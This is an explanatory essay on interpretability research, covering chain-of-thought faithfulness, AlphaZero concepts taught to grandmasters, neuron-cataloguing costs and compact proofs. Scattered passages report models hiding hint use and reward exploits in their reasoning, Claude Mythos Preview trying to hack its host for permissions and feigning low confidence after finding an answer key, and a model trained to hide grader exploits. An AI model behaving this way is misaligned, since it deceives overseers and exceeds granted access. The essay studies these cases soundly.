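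A better reason for preferring one translation is that it works on cases that weren't used to learn it. Geiger and colleagues argue that questions about what a system computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A translation that had only memorised its examples would fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues' translations worked on new sentences, but those closely resembled the sentences used to learn them. A harder test would use sentences of another kind, or changes to parts of the network that nobody had changed before.

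A third group of researchers doesn't think a network needs a single right explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticise the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the real level, and the best description depends on what they want to know. On this view, splitting one feature into several narrower ones, as a larger dictionary does, may not be a defect. The broad feature might be more useful for controlling the model, and the narrow ones for predicting a particular mistake.

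This is a good answer to the worry that "exclusive or" and the tent-shaped curve are different descriptions of the same network. It does not answer Méloux and colleagues, who fixed the purpose and the type of explanation and still found conflicting explanations of which neurons did what. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* combines the two positions. People may choose which questions an explanation should answer, but once they have chosen, how well it answers them is a matter of fact. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

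### The model's own explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this written reasoning is another candidate explanation. In one example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its internal computation. Other studies have measured how often such accounts leave something out.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The researchers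 also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2 per cent of the time.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures from a different test. The researchers asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a bias towards "yes" drove the answers. This happened with 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first.

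In one study, the same model left out the cause of its answer three times in four, and in the other it hardly ever showed this kind of false reasoning. The first study supplied a cause that a model could use without writing anything down, while the second looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions and would miss any omission that did not produce one. Neither figure measures how much written reasoning is false overall, and both come from models released before the middle of 2025.

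The studies show that when a model's written reasoning leaves out a factor, this is only weak evidence that the factor played no part in the answer. If a model wrote only about a mole's border, a doctor could not conclude that the ruler in the photograph had no effect. But written reasoning may be more informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that when hints were complicated enough to need working out, the models' written reasoning usually included them.

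Chen and colleagues could detect an omission without looking inside the model because they had added the hint themselves and could compare the model's answers with and without it. The model's own account has no special authority. Like a circuit drawn by a researcher, it is a hypothesis that an experiment can contradict.

### What a good explanation should survive

No test guarantees that an explanation is correct, but several make a mistake less likely:

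1. **A null model.** The same method should not produce an equally good explanation of a network that lacks the mechanism.
2. **New predictions.** The explanation should predict the results of changes to the network and inputs that nobody used to find it.
3. **Stability.** Equivalent examples and equally reasonable methods of analysis should lead to the same explanation.
4. **Rivals.** Researchers should look for an experiment on which the leading explanations disagree, and report every explanation that remains.
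5. **Scope.** The explanation should come with a statement of the behaviour it covers and how much it leaves out.

The explanation of the network that adds by rotation does well on most of these criteria. It held up when researchers intervened on the network, they can distinguish rotation from the rival method that uses midpoints, and they know which neurons the explanation describes badly.

The explanation of how Claude gets from Dallas to Austin is less secure. Swapping Texas for California gave good evidence that the model identifies the state first, but it did not rule out a second route, such as a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, that also contributes when the model runs normally.

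## Do networks use concepts that people cannot grasp?

Nobody has shown that any neural network uses a concept that people cannot grasp. Networks use patterns that nobody had noticed, and some of the world's best chess players appear to have learned a few of them. The claim that people will never grasp other patterns rests mostly on philosophical arguments about the limits of the human mind.

People may simply not have noticed a network's concept yet. The cat-and-car neuron may be an example, if Cammarata is right that it detects a V shape. Other concepts take effort to learn. Beginners at chess do not see a pin, an attack on a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one, but with practice they learn to spot pins at a glance. There might also be concepts that no human could grasp, however good the teacher. Only these would place a network in the grade of opacity that people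 cannot overcome even with instruments and helpers.

### Arguments from the limits of the mind

In 1989, the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the best-known account of concepts that a mind can never grasp. He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. A rat's mind is closed to things that a monkey can understand, and a monkey's mind is closed to things that we can understand. McGinn saw no reason to think that humans can grasp every property. A property that is closed to us could still be real, and another kind of mind might grasp it easily.

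McGinn's own example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. He argued that we cannot find this property through introspection, which shows us our experiences but not our brains, or by observing a brain, which shows us cells and electric currents but not experiences. In his view, any further concepts we formed to explain those observations would be of the same physical kind, so they would not show us how the brain is linked to experience either. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals, because a monkey cannot even understand a question about electrons, whereas people understand the question that McGinn thinks they can never answer. But people may understand a question without being able to understand its answer.

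McGinn's argument is hard to apply to networks because it depends on people having no way to reach the missing concept. People can read every activation in a network, change any of them and see what happens to the output. Someone who thinks that people cannot grasp a particular feature would need a separate argument that no such experiment could help them understand it.

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) argues from biology that human intelligence is limited. Brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, so he expects natural selection to have given us only as much intelligence as our ancestors needed to survive on the African savanna. If a complete science requires abilities that neither helped them survive nor came as by-products of abilities that did, we probably lack those abilities.

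He adds a statistical argument based on Laplace's rule of succession. If n cases in a row have turned out the same way, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next will be different. No other species we know of fully understands physical reality. With a billion such species, the chance that humans are the exception would be about one in a billion.

The rule treats humans as a species picked at random, which is doubtful. No other species has proved a theorem, so the same calculation would give odds of a billion to one against humans proving any. Wolpert finds it puzzling that human abilities go so far beyond what survival seems to require, and he accepts that culture and technology have extended them further. He still thinks that our language, and the mathematics we express in it, are severely limited. Even if he is right, his conclusion concerns physical reality as a whole. A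 network trained on photographs labelled by people, or on a game that people invented, may never need the parts of reality that we cannot understand.

### Could we recognise an alien concept?

Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of completely alien concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he considered the popular view that different cultures, or scientists of different periods, organise experience through concepts that cannot be translated into one another. He argued that to have evidence that a creature has concepts, we have to interpret some of its behaviour as language, which means working out what some of it means. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it was language rather than noise.

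Davidson argued that we cannot understand truth in a language independently of translation, so we cannot make sense of the creature's sentences being true but untranslatable. He thought that partial failures of translation did not clearly show a difference in concepts either. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things, and we can then describe any remaining difference as one of either concepts or opinion.

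Thomas Nagel replied in 1986 with a thought experiment about people who have a permanent mental age of nine. They could talk about many things, but they would never understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, which would still be true. Other beings might be as far ahead of us as we are of these people. Nagel's example seems to show that a concept can be permanently beyond one group of minds, but it relies on a second group who already understand the concept, and we cannot examine our own limits that way.

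Davidson was writing about speakers, and a network's features are not sentences, but a similar challenge applies to them. If nobody can say what a feature means, it may mean nothing, since an autoencoder can pick out patterns even in networks with random weights. The network's performance helps to answer this. If a network reliably plays worse chess without a pattern, the pattern carries useful information, whether or not anyone can translate it.

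According to Ratti, Paul Humphreys also described a "hybrid scenario" in which scientists translate what a machine does into the terms of their own field, and he argued that deep networks sometimes make this translation impossible. In Ratti's example, a psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a network by hand might choose to measure the thickness of the cortex. A network that works from the raw scans constructs its own measurements, and psychiatry may have no names for them. The example shows why a translation can be missing, but people can supply the missing names.

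### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The best evidence on whether people can learn a network's concepts comes from chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its activations.

The overlap may be smaller in the later stages of a network's computation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as "alien". A simpler possibility is that the deeper layers are closer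 to choosing a move and have discarded facts about the position that are no longer needed.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not have and then tried to teach them. They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves, presumably because the stronger version had learned something that the weaker one had not.

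When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers recorded the activations along the continuation it preferred and along some worse ones. They then looked for a list of numbers v, with as many zeros as possible, that gave the preferred continuation a higher score at every step. To compute the score, they multiplied each activation by the matching number in v and added the products. A list that met this condition became a candidate concept. Suppose there are only two neurons, with activations of 0.9 and 0.2 on the preferred continuation and 0.4 and 0.6 on a worse one. If v is (1, 0), the preferred continuation scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.4.

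Most candidates were of little use, so the researchers tested whether a machine could learn them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's positions. They trained this early version on some of the concept's positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

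The researchers also checked for novelty. They tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the activation patterns that AlphaZero's own games produced in the network, and then from those that grandmasters' games produced. They rejected the concept if the human games worked at least as well, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive. A concept that passes is probably rare in human play, but that doesn't mean people would find it hard to understand.

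Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took a three-phase test. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

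| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 out of 51 (47 per cent). One concept involved provoking a small weakness near the opponent's king, which later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. The player who studied it solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards. He called one of AlphaZero's ideas useful but "not natural".

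Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But if we treat each concept as one observation, the mix of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

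The larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. Seeing any of AlphaZero's solutions might have encouraged the players to look for strange moves, even if they learned nothing about a particular concept. The researchers acknowledge this, though they think players this strong already look for such moves. They had ruled out the same problem for the machine student by also training it on random positions. A second group of grandmasters who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games could have provided the same control for the human players. The researchers call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed.

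The experiment also used only concepts that a weaker network could learn from a few examples, and its method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, so it may have missed the concepts that are hardest to teach. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) concluded that AlphaZero's new knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment supports this conclusion for only some of AlphaZero's knowledge.

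### Patterns that people cannot see

Some networks succeed by using information that people cannot find even when they know it must be there. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Radiologists see no sign of race in a chest X-ray, but the networks achieved an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays (guessing scores 0.5). They also did well on chest CT scans and mammograms.

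The researchers tested several obvious explanations. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diseases predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. Covering parts of the image did not remove the signal. Some networks still predicted race from images filtered so heavily that people could not tell they were X-rays.

Later work has explained part of this. In 2024 William Lotter found that the networks' predictions depended on technical features of the X-rays, such as how closely the picture was framed and how software had adjusted its contrast. These features differed between racial groups in the images the networks had learned from. Correcting for them also reduced a known bias, in which networks missed disease more often in some groups. Lotter thinks many other factors probably contribute, so the finding is still partly unexplained, but the features identified so far are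 easy for people to understand.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that ordinary photographs contain useful patterns too faint for people to see. They were studying adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A network can label an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks exactly the same to a person. Many researchers had thought such mistakes were meaningless quirks.

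Ilyas and colleagues altered a set of photographs in this way and gave each one the label the network now assigned it. To a person, the set was full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63 per cent of normal photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would give 10 per cent. In a stricter version, all the photographs in each category were given the same wrong label, so anything the network learned from the visible shapes would have misled it. It still got 44 per cent right. The faint patterns must therefore carry information about what cats and ships look like.

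Another 2019 paper, by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, suggests instead that people can grasp at least some of the concepts networks use. They showed people images that had fooled a network, many of them abstract patterns, and asked them to guess how the network had labeled each one. Given a choice between the network's label and a random one, people chose the network's about three times in four. For example, people might see why a pattern of black and yellow stripes could pass for a school bus. In 2020, Marin Dujmović and colleagues found much weaker agreement between people and networks when they used other images and other choices of labels.

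The two results do not conflict, because most of Zhou and Firestone's images contained patterns that people could see. Neither result shows that a concept is beyond human understanding. People cannot see ultraviolet light, but they understand it and can photograph the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to the centre of a flower. A researcher can likewise amplify the difference between the original photograph of a dog and the altered one until it is visible. The result usually looks like coloured noise, and nobody has a good description of the information it carries. That information may consist of many weak statistical clues with no simple summary, or nobody may have found the right way to display it yet.

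### New words for what machines know

If people lack words for a network's concepts, one response is to invent new words. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Their best-known example is move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in a 2016 game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, and Hewitt and his colleagues say that nobody has yet understood the general idea behind it. They also warn that familiar words encourage false confidence. If researchers call a neuron that follows the mood of a text the "sentiment neuron", they may forget that what it tracks differs from what people mean by sentiment.

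One objection is that we could describe any new concept with the words we already have. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but think it would be clumsy, like having to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. A short word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". Another objection is that bigger models will come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the concepts of machines with superhuman abilities will probably move further from ours. They cite adversarial examples, which they believe people will remain unable to reason about. The experiments on such images show that people can't see some of the patterns, which is a weaker claim than that people will never be able to reason about them.

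Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. The researchers create a list for the new word, put the word into requests such as "give me a ___ answer", and train only those numbers until the model responds in the desired way. To capture a model's own concept of a good answer, they had Gemma, an open model from Google, score its own responses, then trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Requests for "extremely ___" answers produced responses that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not ___" answers.

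In a later study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain the new words. They trained one word to produce single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, which included "lack". When they asked Gemma in plain English for "a lack answer", the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of answers from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to four. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works as a word for brevity with these models but not with people.

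"Lack" is a strange word for a familiar concept, and anyone who reads about the experiment can learn what the word does in a few seconds, so it is not evidence of a concept that people cannot grasp. The other words in the study's main tests also stood for ideas that people had chosen in advance, such as flattery or wrong answers. On average, the new words moved Gemma 92 per cent of the way from its normal behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's own accounts of the words, moved it 83 per cent of the way.

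A more interesting word referred to answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. English has no word for this quality, and it is hard to say what such answers have in common. With the new word, Gemma produced them about two-thirds of the time, compared with 28 per cent when it had only a few examples to imitate. The researchers could therefore name and ask for a quality that they could not recognise themselves. Hewitt and colleagues had already pointed out that being able to refer to a concept does not mean that we understand it.

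### What would count as failing to grasp a concept?

Researchers need a way to test whether people have grasped a machine's concept without relying on anyone's feeling of understanding. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a machine could teach someone a concept and then test whether they can tell which new examples it applies to. For a concept about chess positions, the learner would have to identify it on boards that had not come up during the teaching.

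The idea that teaching is the real test goes back to the computer scientist Donald Michie. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts that in 1988 he reserved the name "ultra-strong" for machine learning that can communicate what it has learned in a form people can use. The grandmasters made some progress by this standard, because they solved new puzzles. They did not need anyone to put the concepts into words, and Schut and colleagues admit that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts.

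A success of this kind, if it holds up under proper controls, shows that people can grasp at least part of a concept. A failure is much weaker evidence that they can't, because the explanations may have been poor. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which people tried to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative tests, using electrical circuits as examples. Some had only the examples, some also had explanations that a language model had helped to generate, and some had short explanations written by experts. According to the study, the generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. The strategy can't have been beyond human understanding, because human experts had explained it. Without those experts, the same failure might have looked like evidence of a human limit.

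Learners also need time and other people to learn from. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) included the kind of comparison group that the chess study lacked. Its participants solved a puzzle in successive generations, each learning from the one before. Some groups began with a machine that used a counterintuitive strategy, while others contained only people. According to the study, people could learn the machine's strategy and pass it on. A concept that one person cannot learn in an afternoon might therefore still spread through a community that has years to work on it.

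Repeated failures to teach people a concept would not prove that they cannot grasp it, but the failures would be more persuasive if one machine could reliably teach the concept to another. The AlphaZero study came close to looking for such a case, because it used only concepts that another machine had already learned. The grandmasters did worse after the lesson on two of the 13 concepts. But each concept had only about four puzzles before the lesson and four after it, so a single oversight could have caused the drop.

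## Can a network too large to hold in mind still be understood?

Nobody could hold a large network in mind, even if every concept in it were as easy to learn as a pin in chess, but the network may still be comprehensible. No single engineer knows every part of an airliner, yet engineers can explain why it flies and, usually, why it crashed. They rely on general laws that leave out the details, on colleagues who know other parts, and on calculations that nobody has read through. Researchers have proposed all three approaches for neural networks, but it is not always clear who would then understand the network.

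### Counting the neurons, then the pairs

Qwen3-32B, the open model in which Cammarata found that most neuron poles have one main job, is a good model for working out how long a complete description would take. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on six other models, counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the number of neurons in each. For Qwen3-32B, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 64 layers, and the model directory ApX gives 25,600 neurons per layer:

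64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

With two poles per neuron, a full catalogue needs 3,276,800 descriptions. At one minute each, that comes to about 54,600 hours, which is 27 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, or about one year for a team of 27.

A minute per description is optimistic. Cammarata, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, describes a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative. Few people would recognise that in a minute. But even at an hour per description, the catalogue would take about 1,600 person-years, which a large research programme could manage.

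The catalogue would not say how the neurons work together. The number of pairs is

1,638,400 × 1,638,399 / 2 ≈ 1.34 trillion

At one minute per pair of neurons, the work would take 11 million person-years. Leaving out pairs within the same layer, which do not feed into each other during a forward pass, would remove less than 2 per cent of the total. Groups of three would take about six trillion person-years at the same rate.

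Most of these combinations probably don't matter for any particular answer. Arora and colleagues support this with evidence that fairly few neurons can account for a computation. If an answer depends on 100 neurons, they form only 4,950 pairs, which a person could examine in about two working weeks at a minute each. But another prompt may depend on a different hundred, so someone trying to rule out every dangerous combination doesn't know in advance which pairs to ignore.

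Correct descriptions of individual features can still suggest the wrong remedy if they leave out how the features combine. Astral Codex Ten gives an example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time, but blocking those features made the model more aggressive. It had apparently been using them in reasoning such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

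### Can a terabyte fit in a paragraph?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues that researchers should not expect to explain large models neuron by neuron. It compares a network to the weather or a living organism, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons.

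Their main argument is about size. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that a person could keep in mind would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation were possible, they say, the model itself might have been made much smaller. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago. They add that a summary leaves out the unusual cases, which no simple rule handles well and which are often the dangerous ones.

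Like Yampolskiy's argument from compression, this one treats an explanation as a replacement for the model. But an explanation can leave a great deal out, and it doesn't have to fit in one person's head all at once. A medical encyclopaedia has thousands of pages, and a doctor treating a patient needs only a few of them. Hinton's remark gives a reason to doubt that a few rules could recognise pedestrians, but a network might use thousands of rules, each of which people could understand.

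Losing unusual cases is a more serious problem, and the AI Frontiers essay gives evidence that it happens in practice. In a 2021 study of BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset, where it responded to quite different ones. In 2023, a team at DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

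In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this before the study of unlearning in which changing a few dozen neurons brought back some of a model's lost answers. Their examples are good evidence that explanations often cover less than they seem to, but not that better ones are impossible.

### Laws that leave out the neurons

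A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, too many for anyone to follow. Yet we can use thermodynamics to predict that halving the air's volume at constant temperature will double its pressure, because the calculation depends on a few overall quantities and doesn't require tracking individual molecules.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a similar theory of neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. They point out that engineers built steam engines before thermodynamics existed. A theory of networks should be easier to test than most theories in physics, because researchers know the training rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. The main obstacle, they write, is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". They use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, but in Humphreys's sense a process can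 be opaque because it is complex, so their claim is compatible with much of what philosophers say about opacity.

One example of such a law comes from a 2020 study in which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss L, its average error in predicting text, depends on its number of parameters N. When the model had enough data and training, they found that

L ≈ (c/N)^0.076

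where c is a constant. Since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95, doubling the number of parameters reduces the loss by about 5 per cent. Later studies revised the formula, but companies still use laws of this kind to decide how large a model to train.

A student can learn this scaling law in a few minutes and apply it with a pocket calculator, so a person can understand it. But the law describes how models improve with size, and doesn't explain why a particular model classified a mole as cancerous.

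Simon and colleagues accept limits of this kind. They say their theory should not try to describe everything, because a map as detailed as the world would be useless. They also prefer accurate predictions about average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. Predicting averages works well for gases, because the position of a particular molecule rarely matters. But a company may care a great deal about the one prompt in 10^5000 that makes its model reveal a credit card number.

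They therefore expect learning mechanics to support mechanistic interpretability, not replace it, and compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Dean Ball's essay in Hyperdimensional also mentions steam engines, but compares mechanistic interpretability itself to thermodynamics.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend something in between, called representation engineering. Researchers look for patterns across many neurons in a particular model instead of explaining the neurons one by one. In the simplest version, they record the model's activations while it processes many texts about cats and take the average. In a network with three neurons, the result might be (0.8, 0, 0.35). When the model's activations later point in a similar direction, it is probably processing something about cats. Anthropic used a direction of this kind to estimate that Claude Mythos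 Preview recognised it was being tested in 8 to 17 per cent of cases, depending on the test. People can understand the method and use the result, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test.

### Machines that describe machines

Computers can quickly do 27 person-years of describing, and researchers have used them for this since 2023. The figure of 1.7 per cent for GPT-2 XL comes from a project by Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI. They scored GPT-4's descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activations, with 1 meaning perfectly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Human contractors' descriptions also scored poorly, so GPT-4's limitations were not the only problem.

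Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They trained a fairly small language model to write the descriptions, which were about as good as a human expert's on automated measures. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the work among several AI agents, which propose what a neuron responds to, separate any mixed meanings, and revise the descriptions after checking them against the neuron's activations. On three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than those written in a single attempt.

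Agents have also begun to investigate whole models. In 2025 Anthropic trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that grade models' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic then asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the weights or the training data, failed. Later that year Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI agent that could question the model, search its training data and examine its features. Single investigations succeeded 13 per cent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many.

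If such agents improve, they could make the catalogue of neurons affordable and examine many of the combinations. But a finished catalogue would not mean anyone understood the network. The philosopher John Hardwig raised a similar problem in 1985 about a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have justified the whole result alone. He thought we must say either that the group knows the result or that each physicist knows it by trusting the others. Someone understood each part of that paper, but nobody has read all 459,000 descriptions of Llama's neurons, and some may never have had a human reader.

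The descriptions vary in quality too. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists a feature from Qwen3-32B with the machine-written label "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". One odd label is weak evidence about the rest, but an explanation that depends on several descriptions is more likely to contain an error. If each description is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten in a set are right is only 35 per cent. The automatic scores cannot fully solve this, since Heap and colleagues found that descriptions of random networks can score as well as descriptions of trained ones.

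A newer tool, the activation verbalizer, is a language model that researchers train to translate another model's activations into ordinary sentences. According to Astral Codex Ten, the output of one verbalizer indicated that Claude Mythos Preview, after finding an answer key by accident, gave a correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would "look suspicious". The verbalizer is itself a black box that cannot explain its translations, and some of them may be guesses. It is often a copy of the model under investigation, so people who suspect that model of deception have reason to worry about the translation.

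A person can learn from an opaque interpreter by testing its output. If a verbalizer describes a model as selecting a rhyme for "grab it", a researcher can suppress the features for "rabbit" and see whether the line ends differently. The researcher then understands a small part of the network. Without such tests, a good record gives people only a reason to trust the interpreter, not an understanding of the network.

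### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematicians have argued about this kind of trust since Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four colour theorem. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko wrote that proofs had always been convincing to mathematicians, expressible in formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that a person could go through them from beginning to end. Nobody could survey the four colour proof. Tymoczko imagined a community on Mars whose best mathematician, Simon, was so reliable that "Simon says" became an accepted step in a proof. He thought relying on a computer was similar, although we have better evidence that computers are reliable than the Martians had for Simon. He concluded that the theorem rested partly on experiment.

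Paul Teller replied in 1980 that being surveyable lets people check a proof but is not part of what makes it a proof, and that people can find other ways of checking. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof-checking program to verify the whole proof of the four colour theorem, including the computer calculations. Mathematicians now have to trust the checker, but it is small enough for experts to examine.

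A proof written by people can also be too long to survey. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about 100 authors. Specialists understood its parts, and in the early 1980s mathematicians announced that it was complete. But one part had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,000 pages. A community can understand something that no member understands fully, but it can also overlook a gap between the parts its members know. That risk is much greater for a large network, which has over a trillion pairs of neurons.

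Proofs too long for a person to check can still establish facts about a network, as those by Katz and colleagues did for the aircraft networks. But those proofs did not explain why the networks avoided giving bad advice. The proof may be enough for someone about to fly, but an explanation would be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a slightly different network would be safe.

### A proof that gets shorter as understanding improves

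In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to connect proofs with explanations. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the nearly 17 million (64^4) possible inputs.

The researchers then worked out how one network did this and confirmed that the others worked the same way. The attention block divides its attention among the four numbers, and each increase of one in a number's value multiplies its share by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 49, 12 and 7, 50 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest. The network copies the numbers it attends to into its output scores, so 50 gets the highest score.

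This explanation can help to prove that the network is accurate. Each proof has a general argument, which people write, showing that a certain calculation never overstates any network's accuracy. A computer then carries out the calculation on one network's weights. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation. They tried 102 strategies, including these three:

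| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation; runs the network on every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Separate paths for attending and copying; the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the way larger numbers get more attention | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

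The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It is so short because it relies on the fact that inputs with at most three different numbers are enough to cover the rest. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its guarantee is much weaker.

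The guarantee falls because the explanation is not completely right, and the proof must allow for the worst case wherever something is left out. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small influences on a score, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If their signs are random, they will usually add up to about 1 or less. But a proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a total of 10, which could be enough to change the answer. Gross and colleagues call this build-up of unexplained noise a key challenge for the method. A better explanation would reduce it, and they found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter guarantees.

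Their explanation also illustrates Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about unusual cases. The summary "find the largest number and copy it" leaves out that copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.012 per cent of inputs. A second sentence can add the exception, but nobody knows how many such sentences an adequate explanation would need for a model with four million times as many parameters.

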